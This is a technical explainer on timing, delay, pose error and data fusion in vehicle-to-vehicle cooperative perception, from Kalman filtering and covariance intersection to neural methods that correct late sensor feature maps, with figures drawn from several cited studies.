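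In a tunnel, the receiver can keep time only with its own oscillator. An oscillator that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.2 ms a minute, so it would take about 40 minutes to be off by 50 ms. Ordinary tunnels are therefore unlikely to cause large offsets.

The car must also pass the time on to its cameras, lidars and computers. Many cars do this over their internal Ethernet network with a version of the Precision Time Protocol. The main clock sends a message at time *t*₁, and the other device receives it at *t*₂ by its own clock. The device replies at *t*₃, and the main clock receives the reply at *t*₄. If the message takes equally long in both directions, the device's offset is

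offset = [(*t*₂ − *t*₁) − (*t*₄ − *t*₃)] / 2

If the device's clock is 50 ms ahead and each message takes 0.2 ms to arrive, the two differences are 50.2 ms and −49.8 ms, and the formula gives an offset of 50 ms. With network hardware that records these times itself, the protocol can keep clocks within about a microsecond of each other.

The same calculation is less accurate over the internet, where messages can take much longer in one direction than in the other. If the difference is 100 ms, the calculated offset is wrong by 50 ms. A roadside unit that has no satellite receiver and sets its clock over a mobile connection could easily have this kind of error.

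Software can produce the same fault even when all the clocks agree. A camera image may take 50 ms to reach the computer that processes it. If the computer stamps the image with its arrival time instead of its exposure time, the image appears 50 ms newer than it is.

Under ETSI's rules for Cooperative Awareness Messages, vehicles are expected to have "an acceptable time synchronization" with each other, but other documents set the required precision. One of these is the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Basic System Profile* (2019), in which European manufacturers and suppliers revised their position and timing requirements.

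### Sensors that measure at different moments

Two sensors with perfect clocks still measure at different instants unless something triggers them together. If two cars each scan the road ten times a second, their closest scans may be up to 50 ms apart. A camera that takes 30 images a second matches some lidar scans more closely than others. Within one car, engineers can trigger a camera as the lidar beam sweeps through its field of view, but they can't do this across vehicles from different makers. ETSI has each vehicle pick a random moment to start checking whether to send a Cooperative Awareness Message, which helps keep vehicles from all transmitting at once.

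This is a smaller problem than a wrong clock, because the timestamps are correct and the receiver can estimate where each object was at one common moment. To do so, the receiver needs a timestamp for each measurement. If a rotating lidar gives a whole scan a single timestamp, the time for some objects can be wrong by nearly 100 ms, which at 25 m/s is a position error of nearly 2.5 m. An object list avoids this error by including a separate time offset for each object. A feature map usually has only one capture time for the whole scene, and Yazgan and colleagues calculate the map's age from that time.

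### Lost messages and crowded channels

When a message is lost, the planner must keep using the previous one. The effect depends on how soon the sender repeats the information. Landle and colleagues simulated random losses of the server's results, and when 15% failed to arrive, the 95th-percentile age rose only from 220 to 238 ms. A loss could matter much more for the stopped car. The sender transmits the first entry for the car as soon as it detects it, but under the default rules it may not repeat that entry for a second. If the first message is lost, the ego vehicle could drive another 30 m before it learns of the car.

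Large reports are also more likely to arrive incomplete. Suppose a radio packet holds 1,400 bytes and 1% of packets are lost at random. An object list that fits into one packet arrives 99% of the time. A 17 KB feature map needs 13 packets, and all of them arrive about 88% of the time. A 1.01 MB map needs more than 700, so it almost never arrives complete. A network can resend the missing packets, but that adds delay. If it doesn't resend them, the receiver has to work with an incomplete feature map.

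Messages can also arrive out of order. If the ego vehicle assumes that the last report to arrive is the most recent, a delayed report can make a car appear to jump backwards. Landle and colleagues' server prevents this by briefly holding incoming data and sorting them by timestamp, but the wait can make the data older by the time they are used.

Privacy rules can cause a similar break. Vehicles change their broadcast identity from time to time to make them harder to track. Under ETSI's rules, a sender that does this also renumbers every object in its list and reports each one as newly detected. A receiver that relied on the numbers alone would lose track of the stopped car and register a second one in the same place.

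Loss and delay get worse in dense traffic. If 200 vehicles within range of each other each send ten 350-byte messages a second, they produce 5.6 Mbit/s. A European direct-radio channel commonly runs at 6 Mbit/s, and vehicles can't use all of that without their transmissions colliding. Vehicles therefore send less when the channel is busy. ETSI's rules can raise the minimum interval between Cooperative Awareness Messages from 100 ms to one second, and US vehicles reduce their sending rate and transmission power.

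Object lists add to the load because several vehicles may report the same car. ETSI suggests that a sender give low priority to objects that others have just reported, and leave them out if space is short. By default, it may leave out the same object up to ten times in a row. At ten messages a second, a receiver could go about a second without an update on that object from this sender, which is harmless only if it received the other vehicles' reports.

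Sending a separate copy to each vehicle also fills the network quickly. When Landle and colleagues simulated this for 24 participants, the 95th-percentile delay on the link back to the cars reached 301 ms, and only 37% of packets arrived in time. Their 9 ms figure depends on the mobile network being able to broadcast one copy to everyone. When they assumed that this broadcast took 40 ms instead, the 95th-percentile age was 264 ms.

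## How are old object reports brought up to date and merged with the car's own tracks?

The ego vehicle keeps a track for each object its sensors detect. A track is a running estimate of the object's position and motion, including the likely error. When an object list arrives by radio, the software places its entries on the same map as the tracks and estimates where each reported object is now. It then combines the entries and tracks that appear to refer to the same object. An error in an early step can cause errors in later ones, so the software also calculates how uncertain each position has become.

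### Placing the report on the map

An object list normally gives positions relative to the sender. Suppose the sender is at (*s*₁, *s*₂) on the map and its heading makes an angle *θ* with the map's *x* axis. It measures an object *a* metres ahead and *b* metres to its left. The object's map position is then

*x* = *s*₁ + *a* cos *θ* − *b* sin *θ*

*y* = *s*₂ + *a* sin *θ* + *b* cos *θ*

The sender's pose must be from the moment of measurement, because a later pose would shift every object in the list.

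The conversion adds the sender's pose error to its sensor error. Shan, Narula and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception*, built a system that carries both errors through the calculation. In one of their simulations, each car's position had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical error) of 0.25 m and its heading one of 0.5 degrees, and its sensors located pedestrians with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. With these values, the typical error along the line of sight is

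√(0.25² + 0.2²) = 0.32 m

At 50 m, the heading error contributes 0.44 m sideways, which brings the total sideways error to 0.54 m. The uncertainty region is therefore an ellipse, wider across the sender's line of sight than along it.

### Predicting where the object is now

A car that was travelling at 25 m/s when the sender measured it 0.3 s ago has since moved 7.5 m. Trackers commonly make this correction with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting a track forward and correcting it with new measurements. For motion along a lane, a simplified version of the prediction is

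*x*⁻ = *x* + *vt*

*P*⁻ = *P* + *t*²*V* + ¼*t*⁴*A*

Here *x* is the reported position, *v* is the speed, *t* is the report's age, and the minus sign marks a predicted value. *P*, *V* and *A* are variances (squared standard deviations). *P* and *V* describe the errors in position and speed, and *A* describes how much the car might have accelerated or braked since the measurement. The full filter also keeps track of how the position and speed errors are related.

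The first equation assumes constant speed. If the car is braking at 6 m/s², the prediction from a report that is 0.3 s old is too far ahead by ½ × 6 × 0.3² = 0.27 m, which hardly matters. For a report that is 2 s old, the error is 12 m. The last column of the table shows the filter's estimate of its error, assuming initial standard deviations of 0.5 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed, and 2 m/s² for the unknown acceleration.

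| Age of report | Distance covered at 25 m/s | Error if the car brakes at 6 m/s² | Standard deviation from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 s | 7.5 m | 0.27 m | 0.53 m |
| 1 s | 25 m | 3 m | 1.2 m |
| 2 s | 50 m | 12 m | 4.2 m |

At 2 s, hard braking produces an error almost three times the filter's standard deviation. A larger value of *A* would cover this case, but it would also make every other prediction less certain. If the report includes the car's acceleration, the software can add ½*at*² to the position, but this doesn't help if the driver started braking after the measurement.

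Pippuri, Jayawickrama and Ojala (2026), in *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing*, measured this effect in live traffic at an intersection in Helsinki. A roadside radar and a car with a lidar both tracked a second car, whose satellite receiver supplied its true position. The researchers then replayed the recordings, passing on the lidar detections less and less often. With lidar alone, the error for the moving car was 0.92 m at ten updates a second, 1.02 m at three, 2.14 m at one, and 2.89 m at one update every two seconds. The speed limit was only 40 km/h. The error at the lowest rate was probably larger than 2.89 m, because the researchers counted only estimates within 5 m of the car, and at that rate the filter produced such an estimate only 73% of the time.

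The software also has to decide how long to keep predicting a track that receives no new data. *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) simulated vehicles that each dropped an object after 0.4 s without a detection, whereas Pippuri and colleagues kept tracks for about 5 s. A 0.4 s limit may suit a car's own sensors but would be too short for reported objects, because European senders may repeat the entry for a stopped car only once a second. The receiver would delete the car's track and create it again each time.

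### Deciding which entries match which tracks

In the first example of the stopped car, the ego vehicle's lidar eventually detected a stationary car 6 m from the reported position. Whether 6 m is a large gap depends on how uncertain the two positions are. Trackers therefore divide the gap by its expected size, which gives the Mahalanobis distance *d*:

*d*² = (*z* − *x*⁻)² / (*P*⁻ + *R*)

Here *z* is the new measurement and *R* its variance. Suppose the lidar's standard deviation is 0.2 m. If the reported position has a standard deviation of 3 m, then *d* is 2, and the lidar and the report are quite possibly describing the same car. If the report's standard deviation is 0.5 m, then *d* is 11, and either there are two cars or the report's actual error is much larger than stated.

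The software rejects any pair whose distance exceeds a limit, called a gate. For positions in two dimensions, a gate of 9.2 on *d*² keeps 99% of the correct pairs if the stated errors are accurate. When Pippuri and colleagues tuned their two merging filters on separate recordings, the best gates were 32 and 36. This suggests that the real errors were often larger than the filters assumed. A wider gate keeps more correct pairs but also accepts more wrong ones.

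Several pairs often pass the gate, and the software has to choose among them. A greedy method takes the closest pair first, then the next closest, and so on. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. To reduce the work, Shan and colleagues' software stores the sender's ID number for each object it matches and uses that number to match later entries directly. This works until the sender renumbers its objects for privacy.

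If an entry matches no existing track, the software starts a new track. This happens at first with the stopped car behind the truck, so its position on the ego vehicle's map then depends entirely on the sender.

### How a pose error produces ghost objects

A pose error shifts every object in the list together, which can cause wrong matches. Suppose two cars are side by side in lanes 3.5 m wide. The ego vehicle detects only the car on the right because a truck hides the one on the left. A sender reports both cars, but its pose is wrong by 2 m, so both reported positions are 2 m too far to the right.

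The entry for the hidden car is now 1.5 m from the visible car's track, while the visible car's own entry is 2 m from it. Choosing the closest pair therefore matches the hidden car's entry to the visible car. The left lane then looks empty on the merged map, and the leftover entry becomes a ghost object, one that the map shows where there is nothing on the road. The ghost is 5.5 m to the right of the hidden car, just inside the next lane over. The Hungarian algorithm would make the same mistake, since there is only one track to match. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes metre-level errors in satellite positioning, so an error of 2 m is realistic.

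In *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026) counted such errors on a simulated highway where half the vehicles sent object lists. Using only its own sensors, a car detected about 71% of the vehicles within 50 m, because other vehicles hid the rest. With error-free reports added, it detected about 98%, even at several hundred metres. Satellite-positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 m reduced detection by only about 3 percentage points, but produced on average one ghost vehicle in every 50 m band of distance. At the simulated traffic density, a band covering 50 m of road ahead and 50 m behind contains about six real vehicles.

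There were about four ghosts per band when the sensors were very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5 m for an object 100 m away. A good lidar is much more accurate than that. The simulated software also merged each set of reports without using earlier ones. A tracker that waited for an object to appear several times would remove some of the ghosts, though not those caused by a pose error that persists from one message to the next.

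*Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, varied the share of vehicles that sent reports. When 30% sent them, a car with accurate sensors and positioning data detected over 88% of vehicles up to 300 m away. But position errors for vehicles within 50 m rose as more vehicles sent reports. Some ghost objects appeared even with accurate data, because the matching rules left some duplicate entries unmerged.

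### Estimating the sender's pose error

If the ego vehicle also detects some of the objects in a list, it can use them to estimate how far the list is shifted. *CoMET* (Sun, Huang and Cao, 2026) tests this on V2X-Seq, a set of recordings from real roads with lidars on a vehicle and on roadside units. The software moves each reported box forward using its speed between two successive messages, then compares it with the vehicle's own detections. If the matched boxes are each about a metre too far left, the software moves the whole list a metre to the right, including the objects that the vehicle can't detect.

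A single message often gives too little evidence to estimate the shift. In 38% of messages, the software found no object that the vehicle had also detected. But the shift changes little between messages, which arrive ten times a second, so a Kalman filter can track it as if it were an object, pooling roughly the last second of evidence. When a message contains no shared objects, the filter keeps its last estimate and increases the uncertainty.

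Sun and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is higher when a system finds more of the real vehicles and reports fewer false ones. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by its box and the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. The researchers averaged the scores over delays of 0 to 400 ms.

| How the reports are placed | Score |
|---|---|
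| No reports, vehicle's own lidar only | 62.2 |
| Reports, using the poses available while driving | 63.2 |
| Reports, with the shift tracked by CoMET | 66.6 |
| Reports, with corrections calculated from human labels | 69.5 |

Without correction for the shift, the reports were almost useless by this measure. Pose error lowered the score by 6.3 points, while increasing the delay from 0 to 400 ms lowered it by 2.3 points when the poses were good. The strict overlap rule is part of the reason. For a car 1.8 m wide, a sideways shift of 0.32 m is enough to fail it, though a planner could often tolerate that much. When the required overlap was 50%, uncorrected reports raised the score from 70.9 to 74.3, and CoMET raised it to 78.9.

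The labels also have faults. The dataset's correction is exactly zero for 28% of the test messages, mostly because there was no shared object to calculate it from. This missing correction also affects the official true positions of vehicles seen only from the roadside. Sun and colleagues repeated the scoring with two alternative sets of true positions, and CoMET still improved the results.

In the stopped-car example, the truck could serve as the shared object if the sender also reported it. The ego vehicle measures only the truck's rear, so the comparison would reveal a sideways error better than a lengthwise one. The sideways error determines which lane the stopped car appears to be in. But CoMET's correction moves all objects by the same amount, so it can't fully correct a heading error in the sender, which shifts distant objects more than near ones.

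### Combining the two estimates

Once the software has matched a report to a track, the Kalman filter combines them in its update step:

*K* = *P*⁻ / (*P*⁻ + *R*)

*x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *x*⁻)

*P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻

The gain *K* is the weight given to the new information. Suppose the ego vehicle's track puts a car 100 m ahead with a variance of 1 m², and a report puts it 102 m ahead with a variance of 4 m². The gain is 1/5, so the combined position is 100.4 m and its variance is 0.8 m². If the report were 2 s old and had a variance of about 17 m², as in the last row of the earlier table, the gain would fall to 1/18 and the report would move the position estimate by only 11 cm.

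### Reports that arrive out of order

The filter's equations run forward in time, so the software can't simply apply a report that arrives out of order. For example, the ego vehicle may already have updated a track with lidar data from 0.1 s ago when it receives a report containing data about the same car from 0.3 s ago. The software can handle such a report in three ways.

The software can hold all incoming data in a buffer and sort it, as Landle and colleagues' server does, before running the ordinary filter. This is simple, but a 300 ms buffer would make the car's own lidar data 300 ms older, and a report that took longer would still arrive too late.

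In the **roll back and replay** method, the software stores recent estimates and measurements. When a late report arrives, it returns to the last estimate before the report's timestamp and reapplies everything since then in timestamp order. *To Compute or not to Compute?* (2022) describes this as a chain of alternating updates and predictions, starting from the oldest measurement. The result is the same as if nothing had been late, but the method takes memory and computing time. Suppose ten sources each measure 100 objects ten times a second. Replaying 0.3 s takes 3,000 updates, so a separate replay for each of the 100 lists that arrive every second would take 300,000 updates a second. Handling several late lists in one replay reduces the work. The software may also have to repeat the matching, because the late report can change which measurement belongs to which track.

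**The software can correct the current track directly.** It estimates where the object was at the time of the late measurement, compares the two positions and uses the difference to adjust the track. This avoids storing and replaying the measurements, but the mathematics is harder. A filter predicting forward can treat future random changes in speed as independent of its current state. It can't do this when estimating backward, because those changes have already affected the current state. Earlier methods accounted for this only partly. *Update with out-of-sequence measurements in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, 2000) gives an exact correction for a measurement that falls within the last update interval. *One-step solution for the multistep out-of-sequence-measurement problem in tracking* (Bar-Shalom, Chen and Mallick, 2004) gives a correction for measurements several intervals old that still takes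 a single step. This involves some approximation, and the software can't revise its earlier matches without the stored data.

Since each entry in an object list usually includes a speed, the software can also move the entry itself forward to the present and then combine it with the track. But if the tracked car brakes during the last 0.1 s, the predictions from the report and from the lidar track are both too far ahead, and their errors are no longer independent. A feature map needs a different kind of correction because it has no separate objects to move.

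### Counting the same observation twice

The update equations assume that the two estimates have independent errors. If two sensors each locate a car with a variance of 1 m², and their errors are independent, averaging the positions reduces the variance to 0.5 m². But suppose vehicle A detects the car and reports it to both the ego vehicle and vehicle B, which can't see the car and passes the estimate on in its own list. The ego vehicle then receives two estimates based on the same observation. The variance of their average is still 1 m², but the Kalman update gives 0.5 m².

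Each further copy makes this worse. After ten copies, the calculated variance is 0.1 m², although the real one is still 1 m². This error can make the software reject a correct match. Suppose the ego vehicle's lidar detects the car 2 m from the track, with a variance of 0.25 m². With the correct track variance, the gap is 1.8 standard deviations, and the measurement matches. With the false variance, the gap is 3.4 standard deviations, outside a 99% gate. The software would keep the wrong position and create a second car beside it.

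Reports can share errors even without copying. Ten successive lists from one sender may all contain the same 2 m pose error. If the receiving car treated those errors as independent, it would reduce the calculated standard deviation to 0.63 m, but the reported position would still be 2 m off.

In principle, vehicles could record where every estimate came from and remove the shared part. Shan and colleagues point out that this would require fields that the European message format doesn't have. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, also consider such tracking impractical in a large network, where data can travel between vehicles by many routes.

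### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a method in the 1990s that needs no record of shared data. Covariance intersection combines estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂, with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, as follows:

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* [*ω x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*P*₂]

The software chooses the weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. Without the weights *ω* and 1 − *ω*, these would be the ordinary formulas for independent estimates. Because the weights add up to 1, the method never counts more than one estimate's worth of information. For example, two estimates that each have a variance of 1 m² give a combined variance of 1 m² for any *ω*, which is correct when both come from the same observation.

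The method guarantees that the calculated uncertainty is never smaller than the real one, however the errors are related, as long as neither input understates its own error. The same guarantee holds in two dimensions, where the variances become matrices that describe error ellipses. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, proved that no other method gives a tighter guarantee for two estimates when nothing is known about how their errors are related. A tighter guarantee may exist for three or more estimates.

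Covariance intersection discards information when the errors are independent. In one dimension, it selects the estimate with the smaller variance. If the variances are 1 and 4 m², the result is 1 m², whereas combining them as independent estimates would give 0.8 m². The method gains more when the error ellipses point in different directions. Suppose one sender is behind a car and locates it with standard deviations of 0.3 m along the road and 1 m across it, while another is in a side road and has the reverse errors. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 0.41 m in both directions. If the errors were known to be independent, the standard deviation would be 0.29 m and the variance would be half as large.

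Shan and colleagues' simulation shows how much this caution can increase uncertainty. Four cars and a roadside unit exchanged lists of nine pedestrians standing in a grid. When the roadside unit sent its tracks, one car calculated a standard deviation of about 0.42 to 0.45 m for the pedestrians that the roadside unit could detect but the car couldn't. When the roadside unit sent its individual detections instead, the standard deviation fell to about 0.17 m, because the car could treat them as independent measurements and use the ordinary Kalman update. These are the filter's own estimates rather than measured errors, but they are a good reason for a sender to state whether an entry is a fresh detection or an already merged estimate.

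### Testing the error estimates on model cars

All of these formulas depend on the error that each sender states. Andert and Shrivastava (2022), in *Accurate Cooperative Sensor Fusion by Parameterized Covariance Generation*, tested how much these stated errors matter with one-tenth-scale cars. Two or four cars, each with a lidar and a camera, drove around a figure-of-eight track while one or two fixed cameras watched from the side. A motion-capture system recorded the true positions to within about a millimetre. The researchers used a small and a large track, which gave four arrangements, and ran each one five times for ten minutes. They merged the recorded detections with and without the fixed cameras.

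They compared two ways of setting the errors. The first used one average value for each sensor, whatever the distance. The second used a formula in which the sensor error grows with distance and the car's position error grows with its speed. For the camera, the average error along the line of sight was 8.8 cm, while the formula gave 3.8 cm at half a metre and 17 cm at 3 m. The average therefore gave distant detections too much weight and nearby ones too little.

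The merged positions were more accurate with the formula than with fixed values in every arrangement, by a factor of 1.42 on average and 1.78 at best. A car's own positioning system had an error of 5.8 cm, which merging with the formula reduced to 2.4 cm in the best case. Merging with fixed values increased the error to between 6.0 and 6.2 cm on the large track with two cars and no fixed cameras.

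The formula helped even though distance explained only 18% of the variation in the camera's error and 35% in the lidar's. The cars drove indoors at half a metre a second, though, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to full-size vehicles in traffic.

On the road in Helsinki, Pippuri and colleagues gained much less from merging. The best combination of lidar and roadside radar had an error of 0.81 m, compared with 0.84 m for the lidar alone. They also deleted the lidar's detections of the target car for up to ten seconds at a time, to imitate a blocked view. Even then, adding the radar didn't reduce the error, and during the ten-second gaps the average error was 2.8 m with prediction alone and 2.9 m with the radar. The radar could seldom fill the gap because, on its own, it had tracked the car to within 5 m only 22% of the time.

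## Can neural networks correct shared sensor features that arrive late?

The receiving car can update a late object list by moving each object forward at its reported speed. A feature map is a grid of cells with no object labels or speeds, so it can't be updated this way. In 0.3 s, a car travelling at 25 m/s crosses about nine of the 0.8 m cells that Yazgan and colleagues use, while the parked cars, kerbs and walls around it stay where they are. Shifting the whole grid to correct the moving car's position would misplace everything around it.

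Moving only the cells under the car doesn't fully work either. The network computes each cell from a wide area around it, so a car also affects cells outside its outline. Moving a car-sized block of cells leaves some of those effects behind and carries along some of the old background. The ego vehicle can correct for its own motion and the sender's by rotating and shifting the grid, if it has the right poses. For other moving objects, researchers have trained networks to estimate the change.

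### How researchers score a correction

Researchers judge these networks by how well the ego vehicle detects other vehicles from the merged map. The detector draws a box around each vehicle and gives the box a confidence. As in the CoMET test, a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the real vehicle's box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. If a box has the right size and heading but is *s* metres too far along the road, and the car is *L* metres long, then

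overlap = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* + *s*)

For a car 4.5 m long, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes falls below 0.7 when the predicted box is misplaced by 0.8 m along the car's length, and below 0.5 at 1.5 m. A car at 25 m/s covers 0.8 m in 32 ms, so the score at the 0.7 threshold is very sensitive to delay, while the score at 0.5 depends more on whether the system detected the car at all.

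Average precision combines these results into one number. The software ranks all the boxes by confidence and works down the list. At each correct box, it calculates what share of the boxes so far are correct. It then averages these shares over all the real vehicles, counting zero for any that the detector missed. Suppose there are three vehicles, and the boxes in order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong and correct. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which gives an average precision of 0.92. Some papers multiply the result by 100, so 0.664 and 66.4 are the same score.

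Most of the tests use three datasets described in *Sparse2comm* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). DAIR-V2X contains real lidar and camera recordings from a car and roadside units on city streets. V2V4Real comes from two cars that drove 410 km on real roads, and has about 20,000 lidar scans and 240,000 labelled boxes. OPV2V is simulated, so the position of every vehicle is known exactly. Researchers add the delay afterwards by pairing the ego vehicle's scan with an older scan from the sender.

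### Methods from 2022 to 2025

Early work tried to predict the whole current map from past ones. In *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception*, Lei, Ren and colleagues (2022) showed a scene in which merging a one-second-old map made detection worse than using no shared data. Their network, SyncNet, stores the last few maps from each sender and reads them in order, updating an internal memory each time. It then predicts the maps that follow, using each prediction as the next input, until it reaches the present. It also predicts how much weight each part of the map should get in the merge, so that poorly predicted regions count for less. At short delays, prediction errors did more harm than the delay itself, so SyncNet blends the predicted map with the one that arrived, in proportions that depend on the delay.

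SyncNet assumes that maps arrive at equal intervals, which real messages often don't. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Asynchrony-Robust Collaborative Perception via Bird's Eye View Flow*, also objected that regenerating every cell adds errors to background that hasn't changed. Their system, CoBEVFlow, moves the existing features instead:

1. The sender runs a detector on its own map and transmits the features inside the detected boxes, together with the boxes.
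2. The receiver matches boxes between successive messages by distance. It accepts only matches roughly ahead of or behind the earlier box, since cars don't move sideways.
3. A network predicts each box's present position and heading from its past positions and their timestamps, which need not be evenly spaced.
4. The software moves the features inside each box to the predicted position and leaves the background alone.

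Wei and colleagues reported a score more than 18.9% higher than other methods achieved in simulated traffic with an average delay of 500 ms. Their design in effect puts an object list back into the message, so the correction can only be as accurate as the boxes in that list.

In FFNet, also from 2023, the sender is a roadside unit that estimates motion from its own unbroken series of scans. It transmits an estimate of how the features are changing, and the receiver scales this to the delay. CoDynTrust (2025) extrapolates each box in a straight line and gives less weight to features where it rates the result unreliable. Yazgan and colleagues point out that this mainly filters out old data and does little to predict what is there now.

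TraF-Align, another 2025 method, starts from each cell of the map it has to build and finds features for it in a sender's past maps. *EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026), whose system builds on TraF-Align's code, describes the steps. TraF-Align combines several past maps, each tagged with its time. One network marks where objects probably were along their paths and which way they were heading. A second network uses these paths to choose 18 points for each cell, and the system fills the cell with a weighted mix of the features at those points.

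Yang, Ai and Zhang (2025), in *End-to-End 3-D Spatiotemporal Perception with Multimodal Fusion and V2X Collaboration*, left out the separate correction. When their network merges the maps, it learns where in the sender's map to look for each object, and it can learn to look slightly to one side if the object has moved. They tested it on real roadside recordings and measured mean average precision, which averages over types of object. The score fell from 79.5 with no delay to 74.3 at 100 ms and 68.8 at 200 ms. The car's own sensors scored 49.0, so the old maps were still very useful. But the network ran at only 3.5 frames a second on a high-end graphics card, or 286 ms a frame, which is longer than the longest delay tested.

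### Correcting only what has changed

Yazgan and colleagues built their 2026 system, the Temporal Residual Bottleneck, on the idea that most of an old map is still right. The system starts with the latest map from the sender and shifts it to account for the sender's movement since the scan. The senders in DAIR-V2X are roadside units, which don't move, so this step should leave their maps almost unchanged.

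A recurrent network then takes the last four maps from that sender, along with their ages, and estimates how the features in each cell have changed. The receiver already has these maps from earlier messages, so the sender doesn't transmit them again. A smaller network compares this estimate with the old map and produces a correction. Before training, this smaller network outputs zero everywhere, so the system starts with the shifted old map and learns only the changes that improve detection.

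The last step is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, which multiplies the correction:

*F* = *B* + *G* × *D*

Here *B* is the shifted old map, *G* is the gate, *D* is the correction and *F* is the map that the ego vehicle merges with its own. The gate is high around places where a detector finds signs of an object, and close to 0.05 elsewhere. A correction of 2 therefore changes a number in the map by up to 2 near a car, but by only 0.1 on empty road. During training, the researchers have the sender's true current map, so they can calculate the correction needed. They penalise corrections that are much too large or that make the map worse.

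The table compares the system's average precision on DAIR-V2X, at an overlap of 0.7, with that of LRCP, a 2025 method that aligns the old features directly and sends the full map. The delays varied from message to message around the stated average.

| Average delay | LRCP | Temporal Residual Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 66.4 |
| 100 ms | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| 300 ms | 63.9 | 64.0 |
| 500 ms | 61.1 | 63.5 |

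At a delay of 500 ms, the residual method lost 2.9 points and LRCP lost 5.8. The two methods differed little at shorter delays. When the delay was a constant 300 ms, LRCP was ahead by about a point. Nearly all the results from Landle and colleagues' server were less than 240 ms old, and at that age the choice between the methods would hardly matter.

Yazgan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system, which tells more about what a learned correction is worth. These scores are for an average delay of 300 ms:

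| What the system does with the old map | Score |
|---|---|
| Shifts it for the sender's movement only | 62.2 |
| Predicts the whole current map instead | 62.8 |
| Moves features along paths predicted by a detector | 63.1 |
| Applies the full residual method | 64.0 |
| Moves features along paths taken from human labels | 64.5 |
| Applies the ideal correction | 66.0 |

Even an ideal correction would score only 3.8 points higher than the shifted old map, and the full method scores 1.8 points higher. Moving features along labelled paths works better than moving them along predicted ones, so much of the difficulty is in working out where each object went. The possible gain is probably small because many vehicles at city junctions are waiting or moving slowly, and the ego vehicle detects many of them itself.

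Delay lowered scores more in OPV2V, which is simulated. Where2comm, a method that sends only the most informative parts of a map and doesn't correct for delay, fell from 78.6 to 66.4 when the delay averaged 300 ms. The residual method fell only from 83.5 to 81.8. Yazgan and colleagues suggest that past maps are more useful in the simulation because its positions and timing are cleaner.

They also tested the system with missing data and with pose errors. With a 500 ms delay, deleting blocks of the sender's map lowered the score from 63.5 to 62.1. Pose errors lowered it more. With a 300 ms delay, adding random errors with standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.3 degrees lowered the score from 64.0 to 60.2, a bigger drop than the one caused by increasing the delay from zero to 500 ms.

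### Correcting the pose and the delay together

Delay and pose errors both put features in the wrong cells. One possible remedy is to correct the pose and then the delay, using an existing method for each. In *CoAnchor*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on V2V4Real by running CoAlign, which corrects pose, before TraF-Align, which corrects delay. They used a delay of 100 ms and an overlap threshold of 0.7. The car scored 40.55 with its own sensors alone.

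| Added pose error | TraF-Align | CoAlign, then TraF-Align |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.80 | 43.86 |
| 0.3 m and 0.3° | 37.47 | 41.05 |
| 0.6 m and 0.6° | 34.89 | 37.39 |

With no added error, the pose correction lowered the score by almost 7 points. CoAlign, like CoMET, lines up the boxes of objects that both vehicles have detected. A badly placed box or a wrong match can shift the whole map out of position, and TraF-Align cannot detect this, so it carries the error forward. The correction helped once the added errors were large, but at 0.6 m the car would still have done better to ignore the shared data.

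On the simulated OPV2V dataset, the pose correction lowered the score by only 0.6 points when there was no added error, and with 0.3 m of added error it raised the score from 73.81 to 90.06. Detections are cleaner in simulation, so the matches are more reliable. A team that tested only in simulation would have had good reason to adopt the combination.

Li and colleagues' own system, CoAnchor, pairs objects that both vehicles have detected, compares their recent paths and uses the pairs to correct the sender's pose. It then moves each object forward at constant speed, as a tracker would, and compares the result with the ego vehicle's current detections. It gives less weight to pairs that disagree, recalculates the pose and then moves the features box by box.

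With a 200 ms delay and pose errors of 0.6 m and 0.6 degrees, CoAnchor scored 44.05, compared with 37.69 for the two-step combination and 40.43 for its own detector without shared data. CoAnchor took 52 ms per frame, compared with 122 ms for TraF-Align. Time spent on correction adds to the age of the data. On the 19% of frames in which a vehicle turned or changed speed sharply, CoAnchor's score fell to 40.63.

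EgoRefine, Kong and colleagues' extension of TraF-Align, also relies on the ego vehicle's current view. It adds features from the ego vehicle's map to the old map before predicting the paths, and uses disagreements between the two to weight them. On V2V4Real, this raised the score at 0.7 by an average of 3.3 points across delays of 0 to 400 ms. The gain was nearly the same with no delay (3.4 points) as at 400 ms (3.3 points), so most of it probably comes from merging the two views better. Kong and colleagues also attribute the gain at zero delay to differences between the viewpoints.

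Neither system can use the ego vehicle's view to check a car hidden behind a truck. CoAnchor keeps such objects and moves them forward without this check, though they still benefit from the corrected pose.

### Coping with missing data as well

Yang and colleagues designed Sparse2comm to work when much of the map does not arrive. The sender picks random patches from the areas around detected objects and transmits only about 1% as much data as a full map. A network in the receiving car reconstructs the rest, having learned from many examples what the features of a partly visible car usually look like. The system treats patches lost in transmission the same way as patches the sender left out.

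It then corrects the delay, followed by the position. For the delay, the sender estimates the motion in each cell from its last four maps, and the receiver multiplies that estimate by the report's age. For the position, the researchers shifted maps during training, and the network learned to shift them back.

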